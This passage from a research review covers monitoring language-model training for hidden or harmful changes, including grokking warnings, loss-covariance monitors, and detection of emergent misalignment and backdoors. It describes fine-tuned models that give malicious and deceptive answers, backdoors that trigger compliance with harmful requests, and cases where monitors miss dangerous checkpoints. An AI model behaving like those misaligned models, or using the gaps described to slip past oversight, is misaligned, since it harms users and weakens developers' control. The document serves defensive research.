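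The middle phase illustrates a possible danger, because if training had stopped there, the mouse would have succeeded whenever the cheese was in the corner and often gone to the wrong place otherwise. Under the free energy formula, such a policy can persist because a simple policy with a worse score can beat a complex one until there is enough experience to justify the complexity.

### Larger models

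Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU, with 4 chains of 100 steps. The sampling processed about 26 million tokens, roughly as much text as Pythia trains on in a dozen steps, so the compute required would not by itself rule out regular measurement. Researchers have applied related methods from the same theory to a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) with 9 billion parameters.

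To check their estimates, Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. In theory, a more complex solution needs finer rounding. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the number of values needed rose almost perfectly linearly with the estimated λ. However, both quantities increase during training, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it appears.

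In models with more than 70 million parameters, λ rose smoothly from step 2,000 to step 90,000, with no obvious plateaus to mark stage boundaries. In Howe's tests, Pythia's induction heads formed at around 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. That was before these measurements began, so the result doesn't show that the coefficient misses their formation in large models. But models still learn a great deal after step 2,000, and the curve for the whole network did not divide that learning into stages. Some researchers therefore estimate the coefficient for individual attention heads.

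Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge problems with the estimator. In theory, changing β should not affect the result, but in practice it does, and the theoretically recommended value is too small to give stable estimates in these models.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports a more basic problem in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate was hardly local. When the researchers strengthened the pull toward the original weights enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected that pull and contained almost no information about the loss.

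They therefore devised a stricter measurement that stays where the model's predictions barely change, and used it on all 144 attention heads and other components at 154 checkpoints. They had separately worked out which components the model uses to match brackets by removing components and seeing what went wrong. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component tended to accompany changes in that component's importance (a median rank correlation of 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole network.

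As the model learned to represent the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, the standard wide-ranging estimate changed too, with a correlation of 0.46. The strictly local measures did not track this development. The standard estimate may therefore be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't measure λ accurately.

### Does the theory apply to real training?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner that considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas real training follows a single path. Training can't jump to a distant region, and where it ends up may depend on where it started, the size of the steps and the order of the examples. The formula's *n* also has no exact counterpart in real training. Elliott and colleagues match it to the number of episodes the agent has experienced so far, but they acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how the two kinds of learning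 are related.

The best evidence for a connection comes from experiments. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Both Bayesian inference and ordinary training switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the switches. This led to the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" that every sudden change in real training corresponds to a shift that an idealised Bayesian learner would also make. The theory also predicted that λ would rise when regret suddenly dropped, and the mouse experiment confirmed this.

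Some results fit less well. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, λ fell while previous-token heads were forming, and in the regression model it fell throughout two stages. This is consistent with the formula, since a simpler solution with the same loss has a lower free energy, but there is still no full explanation. Most of the supporting evidence also comes from small networks and from researchers who are developing the theory.

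The objection applies more to the interpretation of λ than to its measurement. Anyone can disturb a checkpoint's weights and record how much the loss rises, however training reached that checkpoint. But if the link to Bayesian learning does not hold, there is no theoretical reason to treat a plateau as a stage boundary, or to expect λ to respond to untested kinds of change.

### Signals that don't rely on Bayesian theory

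In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues divided training into stages using simpler statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights. They recorded these statistics over repeated training runs with different random seeds, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which represents each run as a sequence of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics. A stage boundary is a point where the most likely state changes. Some of the states were detours that slowed training. The statistics take little compute, but the method relies on a collection of runs, and a developer may train a leading model only once.

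Another signal precedes grokking, the delayed jump from memorising examples to handling new ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures whether the order of training steps matters. The test takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to the same starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The distance between the two end points, adjusted for the size of the steps, is the "commutator defect". If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. A large defect means that the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 10 times its starting level and a fixed minimum.

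Xu tested the alarm on transformers with up to 1.5 million parameters. On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of those 12 runs and never went off in the other. It also went off before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a bracket-counting task. Some lead times were long. In the slowest run on the command task, the alarm went off at step 3,000 and grokking followed at step 115,000.

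The alarm's timing is a poor predictor of when grokking will happen, which makes such a long lead time less useful. Two runs on the command task with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu found that lead time grows predictably with the time a run takes to grok, but a developer doesn't know that time when the alarm goes off. The two would also rise together anyway if the alarm always came early.

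Xu also examined the path of the weights through training. In runs that grokked, a single direction accounted for 70–90% of the variation in the path. Even a random walk can appear to have a main direction, so Xu compared the real paths with simulated ones that took steps of the same length in random directions. The real paths were more concentrated in one direction, by more than three standard deviations. The concentration began to decline before grokking on the bracket task, but it was still increasing when grokking occurred on the command task, so a decline can't serve as a general warning of grokking.

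For comparison, Xu trained six networks without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and helped to produce grokking in these experiments. None of the six grokked, which Xu reports as zero false positives. However, a false-alarm rate depends on how many networks set off the alarm, not how many grokked. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well past the tenfold part of the threshold. It is unclear whether the fixed minimum would have prevented a false alarm.

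Other signals can take less compute. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tracked how much attention heads differ in how widely they spread their attention. Computing this and a measure of how similar the heads' attention patterns are added about 3% to training time. Over 11 checkpoints, the first measure had a correlation of 0.46 with an estimate of the local learning coefficient, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.20 to 0.82, is too wide to tell whether it could replace that more compute-intensive estimate.

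## How can losses on single examples reveal learning that the average hides?

The loss curve of a large training run can be the sum of many sudden changes, even though it usually looks smooth. The same is true of the local learning coefficient, which also looked smooth in the larger Pythia models.

### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model learns a long series of skills, and each one lowers the total loss by 1 nat along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The midpoints of consecutive drops are 1,000 steps apart, and each drop takes about 1,100 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete. Each skill's own curve has an obvious step, but the total loss falls in an almost straight line, at a rate between 0.86 and 1.14 nats per 1,000 steps. If each drop takes twice as long, the rate varies by about 0.2%, which is too little to see in a real training run.

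Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens in an idealised case in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their network learns to imitate a function made up of many separate features of different strengths. It makes almost no progress on a feature for a long time and then learns it quickly, and the wait is longer for weaker features. If the strengths are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the network learns the tenth feature about ten times as late as the first, and learning it removes only a hundredth as much error. The total error then falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time.

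Similar evidence comes from real text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the losses of about a million individual tokens, then divided training into ten intervals and picked five examples with a strong signal from each. In these examples, the loss fell from one level to a lower one within a limited period, at widely different points in training. This shows that such drops occur throughout training, but because the examples were picked for their strong signal, they don't show how much of the learning happens this way.

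An average can also hide a sudden change because most examples don't require the new skill. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on lists of algebra facts, written in symbols whose meaning changed from one list to the next. With 200 facts in a list, a model could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact, so learning to answer the rest could raise its overall accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. When the researchers tested only questions that ruled out copying, accuracy stayed low at first and then rose abruptly. They could isolate these questions only because they had already thought of copying. A skill-agnostic method needs another way to find groups of examples that depend on the same new skill.

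The obvious approach, grouping examples whose losses fall at the same time, works poorly if an example depends on several skills. A token that depends on two skills may improve first with one group of tokens and later with another, so its overall loss curve matches neither group. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) compared models of different sizes instead of checkpoints from one run, and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Only some tokens improved in a single drop, and a few of those drops may have been noise.

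### Splitting each example's loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), to deal with this problem. They assume that learning a skill moves the weights in a particular direction, so they split each example's loss curve by direction before looking for groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals through the run, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already on the list. At the end, drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since it probably reflects weights swinging back and forth.
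2. Split the loss. Between each checkpoint and the next, estimate how much of the change in each example's loss came from movement along each direction. Adding up these changes gives every example a separate curve for each direction.
3. Group the curves. For each direction, use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar curves, leaving out any that fit nowhere. An example can belong to different groups in different directions.
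4. Locate the breakthroughs. Find the sharpest bend in each curve. If the bends in a group come, on average, after the ordinary loss curve has flattened, the group has a "hidden breakthrough".

The estimate in the second step is the slope multiplied by the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Suppose an example's loss falls by 0.5 nats per unit of movement in some direction. If the weights move 0.2 units that way, the estimated drop before the correction is 0.1 nats. If the curvature is 2, the correction is ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 0.04 nats, which reduces the drop to 0.06 nats.

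For the fourth step, the bend is the time *t* that gives the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where *f* is the curve and Δ is a fixed number of steps. For a score that rises, such as accuracy, this picks out the start of a jump. For a loss that falls, the formula as published picks out the end of the drop. If four successive measurements of the loss are 2, 2, 1 and 1, the formula gives −1 at the second measurement, just before the drop, and +1 at the third, just after it. This makes little difference when researchers look back over a finished run, but a live monitor would need to detect the start.

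The formula comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), a study of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The study found that even a visible drop in the loss can combine two events. BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. First, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only after that. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities did not emerge either. The first event was therefore a real precursor of the second, although both occurred during the same drop in the loss.

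### Does POLCA find real skills?

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on the roughly 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew which digits of each answer involved a carry, so they could check whether any group was mostly those digits. For comparison, they grouped the plain loss curves, split the loss by individual weights, and ran POLCA with other sets of directions.

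| Method | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, directions found with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30.4% |

With random digits, 45% of sums have a carry into the tens place and 49.5% have one into the hundreds place, so the best group from the plain loss curves was little better than chance. POLCA's purest group also contained about 74% of the relevant carries, not counting examples that the clustering algorithm left out.

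The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it forms separate groups for each of up to 50 directions and the table gives only the best group. Random directions have the same advantage and reached 90% purity, so high purity is only weak evidence that the sharply curved directions are special. The hidden breakthroughs are better evidence, since random directions revealed very few of them. The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task, which they could do only because they knew what they were looking for.

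The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, without a list of skills to check against. Of the 26 directions kept from an initial 30, 22 had at least one group with a simple label, meaning that one or two parts of speech described most of the group. In one such group, the model was learning to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Grouping the plain loss curves revealed only a relatively simple skill, completing nouns made of several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

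The losses on some groups of examples moved in opposite directions. One group contained phrases that rename a noun, like "a retired pilot" in "my neighbour, a retired pilot", and another contained similar phrases with a different function, such as items in a list. Along one direction in the weights, the loss on one of these groups fell as the loss on the other rose. Such changes partly cancel out in an average, so the average loss can change little even when the losses on single examples change a lot.

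The English results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones because a group with a simple grammatical label may not correspond to a skill. A fair test would check how often random groups of the same size get simple labels. Parts of speech also can't describe most of the skills that matter for safety.

POLCA needs the finished training run, so it cannot yet monitor training live. A live version would have to use only the directions found so far and recognise a drop in loss before it ended.

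Monitoring training this way would also require frequent checkpoints. In the English test, the researchers took measurements every 200 steps of a 14,000-step run. They expect that measuring this often and finding the most sharply curved directions may both be impractical for larger models. They suggest that directions that take less compute to find could work nearly as well, but random directions, which take even less, missed most of the hidden breakthroughs.

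### Watching losses move together

Hennick and Corlouer, whose work Howe discusses, proposed a simpler method that can run during training. They reason that a new capability helps with many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should start to rise and fall together when training first moves the weights in the relevant direction. This could happen before the weights have moved far enough for the capability to work, and so before the losses have clearly fallen.

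At regular intervals, the monitor records the loss on each example in a monitoring set. It computes a covariance matrix from a sliding window of these recordings. Each entry in the matrix measures how strongly two losses vary together, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows one of several independent patterns. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, most of the variation follows a single pattern that many examples share.

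Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues. The first is their variance, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity. The second is the participation ratio, (Σ*e*)²/Σ*e*², where *e* is each eigenvalue. This ratio estimates how many patterns make up most of the variation.

If the losses on four examples each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, the four eigenvalues are all 1. Their variance is 0, and the participation ratio is 4²/4, or 4. If the correlation between every pair of losses rises to 0.9, the eigenvalues become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their variance rises to (2.7² + 3 × 0.9²)/4, or 2.43, and the participation ratio falls to 4²/13.72, or about 1.17. Each loss still has a variance of 1, and its average may not have changed.

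The order in which the two numbers change may also be informative. If the heat capacity peaks before the participation ratio rises, a single direction probably dominated first and others became active later. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions probably became active together before one became dominant.

The covariance method takes little compute because each measurement requires only one pass through the monitoring set, while estimating the local learning coefficient requires disturbing the weights hundreds of times. Another version of the method, which does disturb the weights slightly at random, is useful in the first few steps of training, before there are enough recordings to fill a window.

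The numbers are harder to interpret with a monitoring set of realistic size. If 1,000 losses fluctuate independently, each with a variance of 1, then 50 recordings will give a heat capacity of about 20, although the true value is 0, because 50 recordings are too few to estimate the relationships among so many losses. The heat capacity also depends on how noisy training is. Doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies it by 16 but leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so a change in batch size or learning rate could look like a learning event. Comparing the heat capacity with its own recent values under the same training settings is therefore safer than using a universal threshold.

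### Why some changes give warning

Physicists and ecologists have long used fluctuations as warnings of tipping points. As a stable system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a phenomenon called critical slowing down.

If a ball in a bowl receives a random knock at every step, it rolls back more slowly as the bowl becomes shallower, and the effects of successive knocks build up. When the ball loses half its displacement at each step, the variance of its position is about 1.3 times the variance of a single knock, and the correlation between successive positions is 0.5. When it loses only 10% per step, the variance is about 5.3 times as large as that of a single knock and the correlation is 0.9. When it loses 1%, the figures are about 50 times and 0.99. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes,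 2026) describes how ecologists look for rising variance and rising correlation in records of lakes, reefs, forests and fisheries.

Ecologists have also used the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. Chen, O’Dea and colleagues (2019), in *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions*, studied systems with many parts, in which the bowl becomes shallower in only one direction. The variance grows much faster in that direction, so the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. They showed this in simulations of three ecosystems, each divided into 400 patches. The pattern associated with the largest eigenvalue also helped to show which patches were most vulnerable. Similarly, the dominant pattern in a network's losses might show an investigator which examples to look at first.

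The ecological argument assumes that the system is close to an equilibrium and that a change in a single quantity can cause the transition. A network in training is not at such an equilibrium, because its losses are still falling. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that growing fluctuations could warn of a transition, but it does not guarantee that they will.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) predicts such a warning in a simplified model of how attention learns to copy. In the first transition, the network's use of its context grows continuously from zero. As this transition approaches, the surface that governs learning becomes flatter and the fluctuations grow. At first, though, the network averages over earlier tokens instead of copying the right one. An alarm at this stage would detect the averaging, and copying might not follow.

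Physicists call a transition of this kind second-order, or continuous, because the old state gradually loses its stability and the new behaviour grows from nothing. In a first-order transition, the system jumps from one state to a separate one. The old state can be as stable as ever when this happens, so the system may not slow down before it jumps. The idealised learner's switch from a simple solution to a complex one is first-order, because the simple solution need not become unstable beforehand.

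Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that systems do slow down just before the jump if they stay in the old valley until it disappears. They also describe three ways a system can tip without slowing down: a large random fluctuation, a sudden external shock, and conditions that change faster than the system can follow. The start of fine-tuning is arguably a shock of this kind, because the developer replaces the training data all at once. In some systems, the valley even narrows before a transition, so the fluctuations shrink. A monitor that looks only for rising variance would miss these cases.

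Even when a system does slow down, the measurements may not reveal it. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) simulated predators that eat only adult prey, and slowly raised the predators' death rate until the predator population collapsed. The number of predators showed no warning sign. Fluctuations in the number of young prey grew only when random disturbances affected the young directly or affected each population independently. When the disturbances affected only adult prey, or affected all three populations identically, none of the populations showed a warning sign, because the system was losing stability almost entirely along the direction of the young prey and those disturbances barely pushed it that way.

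More directions can make this worse. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable directions can mask the growing variance of the unstable one. Tracking the whole covariance matrix should help because it can separate the directions, but only if the monitoring set includes examples that the coming change affects.

### Sudden and gradual learning

Hennick and Corlouer tested their method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. They report that it detected the transitions early in all four settings, with essentially no tuning. Almost all of these transitions were already known and reproducible, so the researchers could compare when the heat capacity rose with when the change occurred. As Howe points out, they don't report lead times or a false-alarm rate.

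The deep linear networks suggest how the method could give an early alarm even for a first-order transition. Such a network first turns its weights towards a useful new direction, which has little effect on the loss, and then strengthens that direction, which lowers the loss quickly. The losses on single examples begin to fluctuate together while the network is still turning, so here the monitor detects a change that has already begun but has not yet had much effect on performance.

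A skill learned gradually would also make one of the eigenvalues in Hennick and Corlouer's work grow larger than the rest, because losses that fall steadily together are all higher at the start of the window than at the end, which alone makes them vary together. The size of this effect depends strongly on the speed of learning. If a group of losses falls by *D* within one window, the shared trend produces an eigenvalue proportional to *D*², which adds roughly *D*⁴ to the heat capacity. A skill that takes ten windows to learn instead of one lowers the losses by a tenth as much in each window, so its effect on the heat capacity is about 10,000 times smaller, and ordinary noise would probably hide it.

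Developers could lower the alarm threshold to catch slower learning, but they would then get more alarms from the steady improvement throughout training. They could instead subtract the trend from each loss before computing the covariance, as ecologists often do with their data. The monitor would then respond mainly to shared fluctuations and be even less likely to detect a skill that a model learned smoothly.

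## Can harmful change be told from harmless change without naming the harm?

Training constantly changes a network, and developers can't investigate every change. The fourth premise of the argument for skill-agnostic monitoring is that a dangerous development disturbs general statistics in a way that stands out from ordinary learning. Fine-tuning is a convenient way to test this, because researchers can train some copies of a model on harmful examples and others on closely matched harmless ones, then check whether a general statistic distinguishes the two groups.

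### Emergent misalignment

Most of these tests use emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for. The model then gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching-material result suggests that the harm spreads because of the apparent intent behind the code, since those models also learned to write insecure code.

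In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had two versions of the same model complete a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person. The version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down and shooting them.

Researchers at OpenAI found that bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. In their account, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data by making bad advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other behavior more likely.

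The size of the effect varies. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time on prompts about other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affected all 12, though that advice is closer than insecure code to what their test measures.

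Timing also varied. In the code runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became measurable. A developer who tracked only task progress would have seen the models almost finish learning the task before the harmful change appeared.

### An abrupt rotation

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. In the smallest version, called rank one, the addition is the product of one column and one row of numbers. It responds to a single direction in the incoming activations and changes the output along a single direction. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

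Turner and colleagues (2025) found that a rank-one addition to a single matrix can produce emergent misalignment. They also found that the addition's direction turned abruptly during training. To measure this, they took the vector *v* that defines the direction and compared its position at step *t* with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, using the cosine of the angle between

*v*(*t* + 5) − *v*(*t*) and *v*(*t* − 5) − *v*(*t*)

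The cosine is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns through a right angle, and +1 if it doubles back. Turner and colleagues also saw a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current batch pushes on the weights. Neither measurement requires a definition of misalignment, so together they looked like a good skill-agnostic signal.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the link with behaviour. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The direction turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and no similar turn stood out in the later phases. Instead, the direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient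 norm jumped when the dataset changed, but a developer would already know about that change.

Rao and colleagues also found a flaw in their data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. A monitor calibrated on such data might respond to answer length instead of harmfulness. These experiments used one base model and mostly one dataset, so they don't refute the original finding, but they do show that the rotation is not a reliable warning sign.

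### Comparing outputs

Another approach ignores the network's internals and asks whether its outputs have changed. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to find phase transitions without knowing what to measure. For a given moment in training, the method collects text from several checkpoints before it and several after it. It then calculates how well an ideal classifier could tell the two groups apart. Their preferred score is

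½ Σ (*p* − *q*)²/(*p* + *q*)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a particular text before and after, and the sum covers all possible texts. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time before a certain moment and 10% of the time after it, and otherwise answers "no", the score is 0.64. If "yes" only rises from 50% to 60%, the score is about 0.01. A peak in the score marks a transition.

The method can find changes that nobody was looking for. Arnold and colleagues also used it on finished models, varying a number in the prompt instead of the training step. When the prompt was just a number, the output of every Pythia model they tested changed sharply as that number went from 2020 to 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer represents 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. The transition was real and unexpected, but harmless. In their tests across training checkpoints, different prompts revealed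 transitions at different times, so the choice of prompts affects what the method can detect.

Arnold and Lörch applied this approach to emergent misalignment in 2025. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports their finding that behaviour changed after the gradient norm peaked. The peak might therefore give some warning, but a developer who tested only the checkpoint at the peak could conclude that nothing was wrong.

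Arnold and Lörch also found, according to Schreiber and Goldstein, that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A detector that measures total change would therefore mostly measure changes in other aspects of behaviour. To isolate the change in alignment, Arnold and Lörch had to name alignment as an aspect to measure.

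### Comparing weights and features

Zhong and Raghunathan use singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix *W* into simple pieces:

*W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base) = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to activations along one direction, *v*, and adds to the output along another, *u*, with strength σ. The method keeps the 20 strongest *u* directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As ordinary text passes through the model, the method records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. It flags any input whose similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

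If all the inputs are ordinary, the *n*th one has a chance of about 2/*n* of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a model with 32 layers, *t* is 1,280, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The true rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set records in many directions at once.

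Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when given a secret trigger. They also tested it on models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge or suppress harmful content. For those models, the aim was to flag questions about the removed material.

| Models | Relevant cases flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
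|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of backdoor | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, backdoor with several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| All weights trained, three types of backdoor | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor added through reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned facts about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

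The researchers think the 67% result was low because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary chats. Detection was much better in a rerun with other trigger words. They also tried a simpler detector, based on the size of the difference between the two models' activations, on five models with backdoors added through reinforcement learning. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it detected more than 96% of the triggered prompts in two models but only 12–52% in the other three, while the singular vectors detected at least 98.7% in all five.

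These results are impressive for a method that has no examples of the trigger. However, it detects the use of any newly learned behaviour, harmful or not. In public models, the directions corresponded to refusals and to harmless habits such as using emoji. Further tests confirmed the emoji finding. Qwen, whose directions were most often linked to emoji, used them in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

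The number of directions for a topic did not reliably reflect how much training data the topic had. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the sampled OLMo fine-tuning data, yet three directions corresponded to them. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% and had no direction of its own. The method also needs some input that sets off the new behaviour, so it can't reveal a backdoor if nobody ever uses the trigger. Developers could compare successive checkpoints in the same way, but Zhong and Raghunathan studied finished models.

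Wang and colleagues compared features instead of weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Of 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment represented a "toxic persona". They found this feature using prompts known to bring out misalignment. When they ranked features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three related features for sarcasm were still among the top 100.

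This is some of the best evidence that a harmful change can stand out without a test for the harm. A person would still have to read the list and recognise which features mattered. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and misalignment was likely to be one of the most prominent changes after such brief and narrow training.

The toxic persona feature was also more sensitive than a behavioural test. Its activity rose substantially in models trained on data with 5% bad examples, although these models scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only once the share of bad examples reached a threshold, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the subject. But using the feature this way is targeted monitoring, because it requires knowing which feature to watch.

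### General signals against safety-related ones

The most direct comparison comes from Nghiem and colleagues, whose monitor tracks a model's drift along seven directions such as honesty and power-seeking. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, using 1,000 examples at a time. They calibrated the monitor on insecure code, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice, and ordinary mathematics. They then tested it on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations, which were meant to cause misalignment but didn't in these models.

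With three random seeds, this gave 36 test runs and 468 checkpoints. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers to 72 questions were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this definition. The labels are somewhat noisy because five misaligned answers out of 72 are enough to make a checkpoint count as dangerous.

For each signal, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For most of the alternatives, the table shows the type of model that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

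| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment-related directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
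| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight change overall | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Tracking seven numbers instead of one does not explain the advantage of the alignment-related directions. A monitor that used only the honesty direction missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, while seven random directions missed 43.9% and seven directions for unrelated traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%.

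The size of activation drift was more informative than its miss rate suggests. It ranked checkpoints by danger nearly as well as the seven alignment-related directions did, with an AUROC of 95.9% compared with 98.9%. Much of its disadvantage came from where the alarm threshold fell.

However, choosing a good threshold for a skill-agnostic monitor would be difficult. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated every signal in the table, including training loss, on 624 checkpoints whose rates of misaligned answers they had already measured. Of these, 167 were dangerous. Someone looking for an unforeseen danger would have no labelled examples of it, so the general signals would probably do worse in practice than they did here.

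The seven-direction monitor depends on labelled examples too. When the researchers calibrated it without any harmful advice and tested it on harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset of stories endorsing reckless sports, it missed 68.0%. Two of the four models then had no dangerous checkpoints left in their calibration data, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in both. This was unavoidable because a random forest's prediction is an average of values in its calibration data, so it cannot exceed 6% if none of those values does.

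### Harmless training also moves the model

The researchers also ran a matched experiment with the sports stories. For each prompt, they had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story to replace the reckless one, then trained each model separately on the two sets. By the end of training, models trained on the reckless stories gave misaligned answers 7–26% of the time, depending on the model, while those trained on the safe stories did so less than 1% of the time.

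Harmless training also moved the models considerably along the seven directions. It produced 72% as much drift as harmful training in Llama, 65% in Qwen, and roughly a third in the other two models. The monitor could usually distinguish the two kinds of run because their drift had a different mix of traits. In Llama, the misalignment rate it predicted for the harmless run was 21% of the rate it predicted for the harmful run. Across all checkpoints in this experiment, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

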